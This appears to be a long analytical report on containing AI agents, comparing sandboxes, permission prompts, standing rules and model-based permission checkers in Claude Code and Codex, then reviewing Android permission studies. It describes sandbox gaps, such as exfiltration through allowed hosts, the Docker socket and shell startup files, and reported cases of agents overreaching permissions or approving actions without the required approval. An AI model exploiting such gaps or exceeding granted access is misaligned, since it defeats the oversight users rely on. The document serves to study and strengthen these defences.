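# Measuring the tradeoff between agent autonomy and containment in deployed systems

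## How agents are contained and what the tradeoff consists of

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser or an email account. A person states the task in ordinary language. The model picks a tool, gets the result, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of the field on this loop. Companies now sell agents that write software, answer email and operate websites, and customers give them access to real files and accounts.

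Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a human decision. Containment is any restriction on what the agent can do or reach, whether a technical barrier or a permission that someone has to give. They trade off against each other because almost every restriction that stops harmful actions also stops some useful ones, and how many of each it stops has to be measured.

The model only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies the tools and controls which actions may run. When the model writes a command, the harness either runs it and returns the output to the model, or blocks it. OpenAI describes the harness in its coding agent Codex as managing the conversation between the user and a model in the cloud, and running the model's commands on the user's own machine. Unless they are restricted, those commands have the user's full permissions. They can read the private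 keys that log the user in to other computers, delete the user's photos or overwrite a colleague's work.

An agent can cause harm in several ways. It may overreach by doing more than the user asked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes an internal case in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An agent may also follow a prompt injection, which is hostile text in a web page or file that the model treats as if the user had written it. Even an agent that is behaving normally may install a software package that contains malicious code.

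### One coding task under four designs

Suppose a developer adds a date library to a web project's manifest, the file that lists the outside code the project uses, and asks an agent to install the library, run the tests and push the result to the team's repository. The agent needs three main commands. `npm install` downloads the library from a public registry and may run scripts that come with it. `npm test` runs the project's own code. `git push` uses the developer's credentials to send the new version to a server.

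A sandbox is a technical boundary, usually around files and network, that blocks an action without asking anyone. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the default sandbox in Codex, which blocks network access, allows writes only inside the project folder and temporary directories, and makes `.git`, the folder where git keeps its version-control records, read-only. The install fails because it needs the network. The tests run without asking the user, though some of them fail because the library is missing. The commit and the push also fail. Codex can ask the user for an exception at each of these points; a sandbox that allowed no exceptions would leave the task mostly undone.

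Even if a malicious library gets onto the machine, the sandbox stops it from sending anything out. But the sandbox doesn't prevent damage inside its boundary, such as the agent deleting half the project or weakening a test until it passes. It also restricts the agent's work, and someone has to configure the exceptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs its own configuration.

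Engineers can recover some of the blocked work by allowing narrow exceptions. The cloud version of Codex has a setup phase with network access, so the install succeeds. By default, it then cuts off the network and deletes any stored secrets before the agent starts work. For the push, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that holds the real credential and attaches it only after checking that the push goes to the configured branch. Exceptions like these can let the agent finish the whole task, but only if someone has foreseen every step.

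A harness can also leave the machine open and use a permission prompt to ask the user to allow or deny each action just before it happens. Claude Code started out close to this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), its default at the time required approval for every file write and every shell command. Under that default, the date-library task triggers a prompt for each of the three commands, another for the commit, and one for every file the agent edits. Any action the user approves runs with full permissions, and the user can't tell from `npm install` what the library's scripts will do.

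A click on "allow" gives informed permission only if the person noticed the request, understood it and wanted what it allows. Permission prompts require the user's attention, which declines after many prompts, an effect called habituation or approval fatigue. Work also stops whenever the user is away. OpenAI argues that a team of agents cannot halt every few minutes for permission to fetch a web page.

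Standing rules let a user or administrator decide in advance whether a whole class of actions is allowed, requires approval or is forbidden. According to OpenAI, Codex has rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands based on the words they begin with. A developer might allow `npm test`, require a prompt for `git push` and forbid `git push --force`, which overwrites history on the server. Allowing `npm test` once then covers hundreds of test runs. OpenAI also applies such rules to network access, letting its own staff's agents reach expected sites, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

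Command rules match a command as written, regardless of what it does when it runs. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project files define as the test, and the agent can edit those files. Broad rules are worse, since an allow rule for `python` permits any program. OpenAI warns that broad rules often remove the boundary that Codex's optional automatic reviewer is meant to guard. Someone also has to guess in advance which classes of action will matter, and any action they fail to foresee still triggers a prompt or fails.

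A permission checker is a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, standing rules apply first, then most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder pass automatically, and nearly everything else goes to the checker. By default, the checker lets the agent install libraries listed in the manifest and push to most branches of the project's own repository, including the main branch, so the date-library task would probably finish without asking the user anything. The checker blocks force pushes, commands that download a script and immediately run it, and attempts to redirect pushes to a server the user never named.

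The user can tighten this in conversation by writing, for example, "don't push", which the checker treats as grounds for a block. The checker rereads the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when the harness condenses a long session. The harness also strips tool results from the requests it sends to the checker, which keeps hostile text in a web page from manipulating it directly. As a result, the checker evaluates an install using only the command and the conversation, not the code inside the package.

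If a checker approves a harmful action, the user or whoever else owns the affected system bears the damage. If it blocks legitimate work, the agent has to look for another route, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Each review can also add a model call and a short delay. Christodorescu and colleagues make the more basic objection that a conventional security barrier gives the same answer every time, whereas a model that correctly refuses access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

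Real products mix these designs. Codex's optional checker, Auto-review, reviews only the agent's requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Claude Code can run its checker without a sandbox, in which case the checker reviews most shell commands. Miss rates from the two products therefore cannot be compared without knowing which actions each checker reviewed.

### How an operating-system sandbox works

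A model can write the same command in endless ways, and no text filter will recognise them all, so the operating system has to enforce the boundary. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a part of macOS, and bubblewrap, a Linux program that starts a process with a restricted view of the machine. Any process started inside the sandbox inherits the same limits. If `npm test` launches a script that launches another program, that program still cannot write outside the project folder.

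Network traffic from the sandbox has to pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each requested host against an approved list. A request for a host not on the list triggers a permission prompt. The agent can act within these limits without asking, which cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

Restricting only file writes or only network access gives little protection. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only in the project folder but can read nearly the whole disk, including private keys. If network access were open, a hostile install script could read those keys and send them to an attacker's server without writing any files. If the network were closed but file writes were unrestricted, the script could add a line to the settings file that the developer's shell runs at startup. The next time the developer opened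 a terminal, which runs outside the sandbox, that line would run with full network access and send the keys.

Some gaps remain even with both limits on. The proxy checks host names but does not inspect encrypted contents, so if the list of allowed hosts includes github.com, an agent could publish stolen data there. An agent with access to the socket that controls Docker, a program for running software in containers, effectively has access to the whole machine. The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but Claude Code's own file-editing tools go through the permission system instead. Claude Code also lets the agent retry a command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission, if the sandbox caused it to fail.

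Products also differ in what happens when the sandbox cannot start. In May 2026, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran the commands without a sandbox. In GitHub's Copilot app, the shell stops with an error if the operating system cannot enforce the limits (GitHub, 2026). An evaluator who overlooks this difference may measure an agent that has no sandbox.

### The measures

Four rates measure what a design stops and lets through, and two other numbers measure the burden on the user. The examples in the table come from an invented trial of 50 coding tasks and 1,000 agent actions, with a permission checker switched on and attacks planted in some of the files. A "check" tests the end result, such as whether the commit arrived or, for an attack, whether the private key reached the attacker's server.

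| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | passed checks on legitimate work ÷ all checks on legitimate work | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Attack success rate | positive checks for the attacker's intended effects ÷ all checks for those effects | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% |
| Miss rate | approved actions that deserved a block ÷ all actions that deserved a block | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% |
| False-block rate | blocked legitimate actions ÷ all legitimate actions | 48 ÷ 960 = 5% |
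| Prompts per task | prompts shown to the user ÷ tasks | 75 ÷ 50 = 1.5 |
| Intervention time | user's minutes on prompts and blocked work ÷ tasks | 100 ÷ 50 = 2 minutes |

Measuring how containment affects utility and attack success rate requires a second run of the same tasks with containment off. Suppose the agent then passes 176 of the 200 utility checks (88%) and 30 of the 100 attack checks come out positive (30%). The checker has then lowered utility by 8 percentage points, from 88% to 80%, and the attack success rate by 26 points, from 30% to 4%.

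Rates per action and rates per task can differ widely. If 5% of legitimate actions are falsely blocked, and the blocks are independent, a task of 20 legitimate actions has only a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of avoiding a false block. Utility in the example fell by much less than that would suggest, which is possible because an agent can often find another way to complete the task after a block. A checker's mistaken approvals may also cause no harm, because the sandbox can stop a harmful command that the checker approved.

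A false-block rate of 5% can also mean that most blocks are wrong. In the invented trial, 48 of the checker's 82 blocks were mistakes. Real sessions probably contain a far smaller share of harmful actions than a trial with planted attacks. If one action in a thousand were harmful, about 98% of this checker's blocks would be mistakes, and users would have good reason to override it.

According to Anthropic's August announcement, its checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands it received and missed the other 116, or 11%. This miss rate doesn't measure how often the checker blocks safe commands, so a checker that blocked every command would have a miss rate of zero.

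Evaluators also have to decide which actions should have been blocked, and they can't always tell from the command alone. Running `git push` is legitimate if the user asked for a push, but it is overreach if the user asked only for a test run. More generally, Christodorescu and colleagues note that the right permissions for an agent are known only once the user has stated the task. Two evaluators can therefore label the same log differently and report different miss rates for the same checker.

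Intervention time is separate from waiting time. If an agent stops for a prompt at eleven at night and the user answers at eight the next morning, the intervention takes ten seconds of the user's attention, but the wait is nine hours. Studies that report only intervention time will favour different designs from those that report only waiting time.

### Defaults in late 2026

Most people will probably use the product's default design, and the defaults changed considerably in 2026. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an opt-in preview on 24 March and made it generally available on 10 July. On 7 August it announced that the checker would become the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The change took effect on 14 August (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through cloud platforms still had to opt in for some weeks after that. Since version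 2.1.283, new sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor use the checker by default on every plan and provider. That version was already out when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reviewed the modes on 28 September. On 22 October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, with the rollout to begin the following week.

Anthropic's documentation in late November still listed the checker as Claude Code's default, but organisations using the company's configuration for US health-privacy law and scripted runs with no user present start with manual prompts. In those scripted runs, the harness denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. Users and administrators can switch back to prompts at any time.

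Codex relies first on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation in June 2026, Codex by default had no network access and could write only inside the project folder, and the user decided on exceptions. Auto-review was optional. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI removed a shortcut for running without prompts and retired the "untrusted" policy, under which Codex asked before running any command outside a known-safe set. On 18 November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described file and network limits that the user controls. In GitHub's Copilot app, by contrast, the local sandbox was off by default in September, and users had to enable it for each project.

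Chat products are harder to characterize. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in late May and early June. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to give it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions. The Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating an email draft, even though the user had selected "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner concluded that commercial agents tend either to burden users with prompts or to take control away from them. Anthropic has since moved many more users from prompts to a checker.

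### The precedent on phones

Phone makers faced much the same choice earlier and changed their answer more than once. Up to version 5.1, Android asked for permissions at install time. The user saw the developer's list once and had to accept all of it or decline the app. Apple's iOS asked when an app first needed the user's location, and from 2012 it did the same for contacts, calendars and photos. Android adopted this ask-on-first-use model with version 6 in 2015. The phone stores the answer and reuses it until the user changes it in the settings. iOS 13 (2019) added one-time grants for location, and Android 11 (2020) added them for location, camera and microphone. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an app generally has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions beforehand, while an agent's purpose changes with each request. Even so, some of the research systems that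 Michael and Roesner surveyed offer the user a phone-style choice between "Always", "Once" and "Never".

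## What phone permission studies found about how people decide

Android's switch from install-time permissions to ask-on-first-use let researchers study under both designs whether people know what they are granting. Researchers have measured attention, comprehension and what people actually want, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers asked.

### Attention and comprehension at install time

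Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, started from a model used in research on warnings, in which a person must first notice a warning, then understand it, believe it and care about it before acting on it. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users in the US and Canada, recruited through ads in phone apps. A month later they interviewed and observed 25 more people around San Francisco. They used both methods because people tend to overstate their concern about security in surveys.

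The laboratory participants thought the study was about how they choose apps. Each one looked for a coupon app on their own phone while thinking aloud. After they had passed the page that listed the app's permissions, the interviewer asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people whose behaviour was counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew the page listed them, and ten did not know the list existed. In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, very close to the 17% in the laboratory. With only 24 people, though, the laboratory result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 37%.

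Three of the ten who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it and had stopped. That sounds like habituation, which would be unsurprising since about 90% of apps showed such a list. But three remarks aren't enough to measure how common it was.

The survey tested comprehension by having each respondent tick what three permissions allowed an app to do. Only eight of 302 people (2.6%) got all three right. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. By that standard, 21% of individual answers were correct, but 53% included at least one right option. Many people thought a permission allowed more than it did. Android put the permission to place calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of the respondents who saw it believed the app could charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% knew that the app could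 place calls.

People did even worse at identifying what an app could not do. In the interviews, Felt and colleagues asked whether an app on the participant's own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Most of the apps had no such permission, but many participants assumed an app could send texts because it had some other permission, such as internet access. To know that an app can't send texts, a user has to know that texting has its own permission and that it's missing from the list, and Android had 134 permissions at the time. Anyone testing an agent's permission screen should therefore ask users what the agent can't do as well as what it can.

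In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. But in the laboratory, where the interviewer asked for details, only five of 25 participants could describe a case, and two of those five had scored very poorly on comprehension. Only two of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had ever acted on them. Felt and colleagues thought a small expert minority might still protect everyone else by writing reviews, since 24% of the laboratory participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Reviews work for an app with a million users, but they help much less when the request is a shell command that an agent has composed for one person's task.

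### Contextual integrity and the requests users never see

Even a user who read and understood the whole install-time list couldn't tell when an app would use its permissions. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, explains why that matters. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the situation, which depends on the kind of information, the situation and the recipient's role in it. A driver expects a map app to read their location to give directions, but the app may violate the driver's privacy if it reads their location that night under the same permission.

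In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how often apps use data in ways that people don't expect. They lent 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged every request for a protected resource. The phones recorded 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. For 75% of requests, the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. Android showed an icon when an app used the GPS receiver, but apps mostly got locations in other ways, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

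The phones also took occasional screenshots at the moment of a request. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had accessed at that moment, and said whether they had expected it and whether they would have prevented it. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request. Across all participants, 149 of 423 requests (35%) would have been blocked. The share was 29% when the app was visible and 43% when it was not. The most common reason for blocking was that the data seemed to have nothing to do with the app's purpose. For example, one participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed a location. Scores on two standard questionnaires about privacy concern did not predict who would block more, so a survey of general attitudes is a poor substitute for asking about particular requests.

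Asking every time would in principle solve the problem of context, but it would interrupt people too often. Earlier research had identified 12 permissions that warranted a prompt at the moment of use, and apps requested them 213 times an hour per person. Only around half of those requests exposed sensitive data, but asking about just that half would still have meant a prompt every 30 to 40 seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues also rejected the iPhone's solution of asking once. They argued that a user may sensibly agree the first time and then be surprised when the app later uses the data in quite different circumstances.

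### How closely each permission model matches users' wishes

To find out how much ask-on-first-use gets wrong, researchers need several answers from the same person about the same app. They can collect these through experience sampling, which means questioning people repeatedly during ordinary life, just after the event of interest. The answers then rely less on memory and reflect the person's actual situation.

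*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) studied 131 people who used modified phones for an average of 32 days in early 2016. Up to once a day, the phone asked whether the person would have allowed a request that an app had just made, given the choice. The researchers told participants that their answers would change nothing. Of the 4,224 answers, 60% were refusals.

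They then used the answers to simulate different permission models. An install-time system allows every request from an installed app, so its decision matches the user's whenever the answer was yes. For ask-on-first-use, they compared each person's first answer about an app and a permission with that person's later answers about the same pair. If someone allowed a weather app to read their location while checking the forecast, then refused twice when the app did it in the background, ask-on-first-use would have been wrong both times.

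The researchers also split the participants by how often they refused. About 47% refused between 10% and 90% of requests, and their answers varied with whether the app was visible. The other 53% allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything. The table gives median agreement with participants' answers. The 80% figure is calculated from the reported reduction in errors.

| Permission model | All participants | Answers vary with context | Nearly always the same answer | Prompts per person |
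|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install-time | 25% | 44% | 6% | 0 |
| Ask once for each app and permission | 84.6% | 64% | 93% | 12 |
| Ask once for visible apps and once for hidden ones | 81% | 52% | 95% | 2 |
| Classifier that uses context | 96.8% | about 80% | close to 100% | up to 12 |

The overall column overstates the accuracy of every model that remembers an answer, because more than half of the participants hardly ever changed their minds and almost any stored answer would suit them. A policy with just two prompts, ignoring which app was asking and for what, matched 81% of answers. Among people who did care about context, the same policy was right about half the time, and Android's policy of asking once for each app and permission was wrong more than a third of the time.

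The classifier, a statistical model that predicts yes or no, used the type of data, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, and how the person had answered in similar situations. Its training data were other people's answers plus up to 12 from the person whose decisions it was predicting. Its predictions matched participants' answers 96.8% of the time. But for people whose answers varied with context, it made 43% fewer errors than ask-on-first-use and still got roughly one decision in five wrong. The 96.8% figure is a poor measure of how well the classifier works for these people, whom a context-aware system could help most.

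Knowing whether the requesting app was visible and which app the person was using at the time helped predict the person's decision, but knowing the requesting app's name did not. Wijesekera and colleagues see this as support for contextual integrity, since Google Maps plays a different role when it is guiding a driver than when it is running unnoticed. Permission systems that grant access by app identity don't account for that difference.

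The 84.6% figure for ask-on-first-use is probably too high as well. The simulation asked only when an app actually read sensitive data. Android also asks when an app makes a harmless check, such as whether the phone has a particular location service, and then reuses the answer when the app reads the location. Earlier work by the same group found that 79% of first-time requests revealed nothing sensitive.

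Wijesekera and colleagues counted errors in both directions. For the median participant, ask-on-first-use allowed something unwanted in 6.6% of decisions and blocked something wanted in 5.0%. Both figures are shares of all decisions, so they aren't comparable to a miss rate or a false-block rate. Apps make requests so often that the researchers estimated a 15% error rate would mean a potential privacy violation every minute.

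### Real decisions on people's own phones

Participants in those field studies knew that they would lose nothing by refusing. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), recorded decisions that took effect. For six weeks, 157 people in the US ran a research app on their own phones. The app detected when they answered one of Android's permission dialogs and, for a sample of decisions, immediately asked them why. Participants granted 2,239 requests and denied 437 (16%). The refusal rate ranged from 10% for calendars to 23% for microphones, and 49% of participants refused at least once.

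Participants' reasons suggest that asking for a permission at the moment of use helped them connect it to a purpose. For 68% of grants, they said they wanted a specific feature that needed the permission. The most common reasons for refusing were that the app shouldn't need the permission, that it would probably work without it, and that they could always grant it later, each given for about 40% of refusals. In 10% of grants and 13% of refusals, participants said they wanted the permission screen to go away. They could choose more than one reason, so these figures don't measure how many decisions were careless, but they show that impatience can lead people to grant or refuse.

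Bonné and colleagues also checked whether people wanted to grant the permissions they granted. Asked right after granting a permission, participants indicated in 10% of cases that they minded giving the app access. At the end of the study, the researchers selected apps that already had permissions on each participant's phone and asked how comfortable the participant would be with the app having the data. Participants answered "not at all comfortable" in 29% of cases. The researchers interpreted the difference between 10% and 29% as a gap between behaviour and attitudes.

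Misunderstanding may explain a good part of that gap. The final questions named specific data, such as the pictures on the phone, while the original dialog named a broader category, such as storage. Discomfort was highest for storage and lowest for location, the permission whose name most closely describes what the app receives. The final questions also covered permissions granted before the study, so people weren't necessarily changing their minds about recent decisions.

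Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, used a similar app with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. Between November 2019 and May 2020, they followed each person for 30 days and recorded about 36,000 permission decisions, of which 16.7% were refusals. The overall refusal rate was nearly the same as in the earlier US study, but rates ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina. Participants had clicked on an advertisement and agreed to install monitoring software, and another 2,207 people joined but left before the end, so the most privacy-conscious users are probably missing.

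After many of the decisions, the app asked whether the person had expected the request. Participants refused 12.2% of the requests they had expected and 26.9% of those they hadn't, so they still agreed to almost three-quarters of the unexpected requests. The difference fits what people said about their own screenshots in 2015, but these decisions had consequences.

### Why one study found 60% refusals and others found 16%

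Participants in the 2017 field study refused 60% of requests, but people answering real dialogs refused about 16%. The two figures come from different questions about different requests, so the gap is not good evidence that people say they want privacy and then give it away.

The plainest difference is the consequence of refusing. Wijesekera and colleagues warned that people might refuse less if an app could stop working as a result. In Bonné and colleagues' study, participants gave fear that the app wouldn't work otherwise as a reason for 24% of their grants. When refusing had no such consequence, some people refused almost everything. The 6% in the table above implies that at least half of the participants with a fixed habit turned down around 94% of requests or more. These people made up about a quarter of the whole sample, enough to raise the average refusal rate considerably.

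The requests were different too. Experience sampling drew its questions from everything that apps did, with more weight on what they did often. More than half of the questions (55%) concerned apps looking up nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location but was not among the permission types in Bonné and colleagues' dialogs. About 42% concerned apps that were out of sight, whereas a real dialog appears only while the app is in the foreground, often because the user has just tapped something. In the 2015 study, whose questions were also hypothetical, participants wanted to block only 29% of requests from visible apps, which gives a rough idea of how much visibility matters.

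The real refusal rate leaves out grants that people didn't want to make. If the 10% of grants that were reluctant count as unwanted, the share of unwanted requests in Bonné and colleagues' study rises from 16% to about 24%. If the 29% from the final survey applied to all grants, the share would be about 40%, which is more than halfway from 16% to 60%. That estimate is doubtful, though, because the final survey covered a different set of grants.

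So the 60% estimates how much of apps' ordinary activity people would block if they lost nothing by blocking it, and the 16% estimates how often they deny a permission when a feature depends on it. Researchers studying agents will have to choose between the same two measures. If they show people a log of an agent's actions and ask which ones they would have blocked, the answers will probably be much stricter than the same people's behaviour when a refusal leaves their work unfinished. Neither measure can substitute for the other, and researchers who want to know whether grants are informed need to ask people about the permissions they have actually granted.

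### What people think a permission covers

Ask-on-first-use also made the requests shorter. Android 6 and later versions group related permissions and show one brief sentence for the whole group. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, tested how people understood those sentences, using 20 interviews and online surveys with 1,559 respondents in total. In one survey, they showed each person the dialogs for four randomly chosen groups and asked what the app could do if permission was granted. Only 6.1% accurately identified everything the groups covered. A typical source of error was the dialog that asked to let an app "make and manage phone calls", because granting it also let the app read the phone's unique identification number.

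This looks slightly better than the 2.6% from 2012, but the two tests used different permissions and a different number of questions, so they can't show whether comprehension improved. Both tests required complete answers, and very few people could state the full scope of a permission under either design.

Some users were also wrong about which design applied to them. Apps built for older versions of Android could still receive all their permissions at installation, even on a phone that normally showed prompts at first use. Shen and colleagues gathered the settings of 4,636 phones in 2018 and found at least one such app on 61.8% of them. Of 180 Android users they surveyed, 38.3% wrongly expected these apps to request permissions later. A user who planned to refuse a request at that point would never have received one.

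### Do explanations inform or persuade?

Android lets developers explain a request before the permission dialog appears, and 15% of apps in Cao and colleagues' data did so at least once. Participants refused 15.4% of requests that came without an explanation and 7.1% of those that came with one. The association held when the researchers controlled for the participant's country, the type of permission and whether the participant expected the request.

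Developers decide whether to explain a permission request, and those who do may also ask at better moments or have more trusted apps. The count also leaves out some refusals. Some apps show their explanation with a "Not now" button, and if the user presses it, the app never opens Android's own dialog. Cao and colleagues found 540 refusals of this kind among English-language explanations but left them out of their rates because only 15% of apps gave explanations. However, those apps make up one side of the comparison. The 7.1% refusal rate after an explanation is based on 1,804 explanations, or about 128 refusals. Adding the other 540, and assuming no overlap, would raise that rate to roughly 28%, well above the rate without an explanation. This estimate is crude, since an irritated user can press "Not now" several times for the same app, but it is enough to make the halving of refusals doubtful.

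An experiment gives better evidence that explanations lead people to grant permissions. In *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), 473 online participants each tried four mock-up apps, one for each combination of timing and explanation. The apps asked for a permission either at launch or in context, when the user reached the relevant feature, and did so with or without a one-sentence reason. Participants granted 74% of requests made at launch without a reason and 92% of those made in context with one. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of a grant by 2.7, while asking in context multiplied them by 1.5. No real data was at stake, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size.

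Participants also felt better informed when they got a reason. Their ratings rose by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale if the request came at launch, and by about half as much if it came in context, where they already had a clue from the situation. But when the researchers asked what the reason had said, only 49% of answers were correct, and 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written it. People give a developer's sales pitch more weight if they take it for a neutral notice. Elbitar and colleagues repeated their analysis using only participants who recalled at least one reason and found the same main effects, so inattention alone doesn't explain the results.

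The researchers wrote all the reasons in the experiment to be specific and true, but reasons in real apps are often vague or incorrect. Elbitar and colleagues examined popular apps and found that about half of the explanations added nothing beyond the fact that the app wanted the permission. Liu and colleagues analyzed some 83,000 Android apps and, according to Cao and colleagues, found that a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect. Shen and colleagues report that the same analysis found many explanations that mentioned only basic permissions when the app was requesting more.

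An explanation that informs people should lead them to grant more of the requests they would want and fewer of the ones they wouldn't. Elbitar and colleagues measured only whether people granted more requests overall, and a convincing lie could also have that effect. To separate informing from persuading, researchers would have to include some requests that don't serve the user, give honest reasons for some of these and misleading reasons for others, and see whether people can still tell which to refuse. The same test would suit an agent that describes its own commands to the user, because the agent, like an app developer, is explaining a request it needs approved.

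Shen and colleagues tested five kinds of information that the phone itself could supply. Telling people whether an app could use the data in the background helped most, and telling them how many other users had granted the permission helped least. Messages about an app's negative aspects changed decisions more than positive messages did. Developers have little reason to volunteer information about background access or their app's negative aspects.

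### One answer for many situations

Moving the permission request to the moment of use fixed some problems. People could now refuse a single permission without giving up the app, and half of Bonné and colleagues' participants refused at least once. People also had a better idea of what to expect. When Cao and colleagues asked participants right after installation which permissions an app would need, most guesses were wrong, usually because people expected requests that never came. When a request appeared, participants said they had expected it in 72% of cases. In the 2017 simulations, agreement with users' wishes rose from 25% to nearly 85%.

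The phone still asks about one situation and applies the answer to all later ones. The first request tends to come when the app is on screen and about to do something useful, but three-quarters of requests in the 2015 logs came when the user couldn't see the app. Granting location access to find a nearby restaurant shows very little about whether someone would let the app track them on the way home.

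Users can correct this in the settings, and many said they relied on being able to, but they rarely did. Only 8% of the decisions that Cao and colleagues recorded were made in the settings menu, and 40% of those were withdrawals of a permission, which is fewer than one per person in a month. An early grant is therefore likely to stand even if it no longer matches what the person wants.

People seem to prefer narrower grants. In Cao and colleagues' study, participants said after 24% of grants that they would rather have granted the permission temporarily, and they were more likely to say so when they felt uncomfortable. Participants with Android 10 could limit location access to when the app was in use, and they chose that option for two-thirds of their location grants. They refused location requests about as often as participants on older versions did (17% against 15%), so the extra option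 mostly narrowed what people granted. The study ended before Android 11 introduced one-time grants, which may have changed these rates.

The "While the app is in use" permission works on a phone because the operating system can detect which app is on the screen, and an app's visibility is a fair guide to what the user expects. Visibility can't serve as a guide for an agent that works in the background for an hour. The nearest equivalent would be a permission that expires when the task ends, which requires the harness to detect where one task ends and the next begins.

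## What phone permissions did to usefulness and to harm

A permission system that closely follows people's wishes can still serve them badly if apps stop working whenever someone refuses a permission, or if refusing does nothing to prevent harm. Researchers have measured the effect on apps fairly directly, by withholding data from them and counting what broke. Harm has been much harder to measure. Most of the evidence is about which data apps could access, and far less is about where the data went or whether anyone was harmed as a result.

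### What broke when apps lost access

Two research groups ran this kind of test in 2011, when Android still asked for permissions at install time. Both modified Android so that it could withhold data from an app that had permission to read it.

*These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For*, by Hornyack, Han and colleagues, describes AppFence, a system with two controls. One gives the app false data, such as a fixed location, an empty address book or an invented device number. The real number identifies the phone, and companies could use it to recognise the same person in different apps. The other control gives the app the real data but tracks it and drops any outgoing message that contains it. The researchers wrote a script of taps for each of 50 apps. They ran the scripts with the controls off and then on, compared screenshots after every step, and classed each app by the worst change they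 saw.

| Worst effect on the app | False data | Blocking private data to any server | Blocking private data to advertising and analytics servers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 16 | 45 |
| Adverts missing | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Secondary function lost | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Main function lost, or crash | 8 | 13 | 1 |

Leaving aside missing adverts, which Hornyack and colleagues didn't regard as a loss to the user, 28 apps kept all their functions with false data and 27 did with blocking. If missing adverts count as a change, the figure for blocking falls to 16 and the figure for false data stays at 28. Blocking also did more severe damage, disabling the main function of 13 apps, compared with eight for false data.

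The less damaging control also depended on the type of data. Replacing the device number with an invented one broke none of the 43 apps that used the number, though six games lost their shared high-score profiles. Blocking messages that contained the number broke eight or nine apps, depending on whether the system reported a network failure or falsely reported that the message was sent. For contacts, blocking did less damage. It impaired two of 14 apps, while an empty address book impaired four, because people need to see their own contacts even if the contacts never leave the phone.

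Choosing the better control for each app would have left 33 of the 50 (66%) unharmed. In the other 17, the affected feature worked by sending private data off the phone, such as searching for nearby shops or broadcasting the user's location to others, so no permission design could preserve the feature and also keep the data on the phone.

Blocking private data only on its way to known advertising and analytics servers reduced usefulness less than any other restriction, and hardly at all. It was also the easiest restriction to get around, because a developer could send the data to the app's own server first and forward it from there.

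These figures probably overstate the damage to a typical app, because Hornyack and colleagues chose apps that requested many permissions and sent sensitive data. But each script ran for only three and a half minutes and may have missed some broken functions. The 66% also holds only if someone knows in advance which control suits each app.

*MockDroid* (Beresford, Rice and colleagues, 2011) tested 23 apps on a system that can report a resource as empty or unavailable. With location and internet access reported as unavailable, every app kept running, but not all of them remained useful. Eleven did their main work on the phone and lost little except adverts and online high-score tables. The other 12, including a news stream, needed remote data and could do very little without a network. Users of the weather and cinema apps could at least type in the missing location.

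### Why false data breaks less than a refusal

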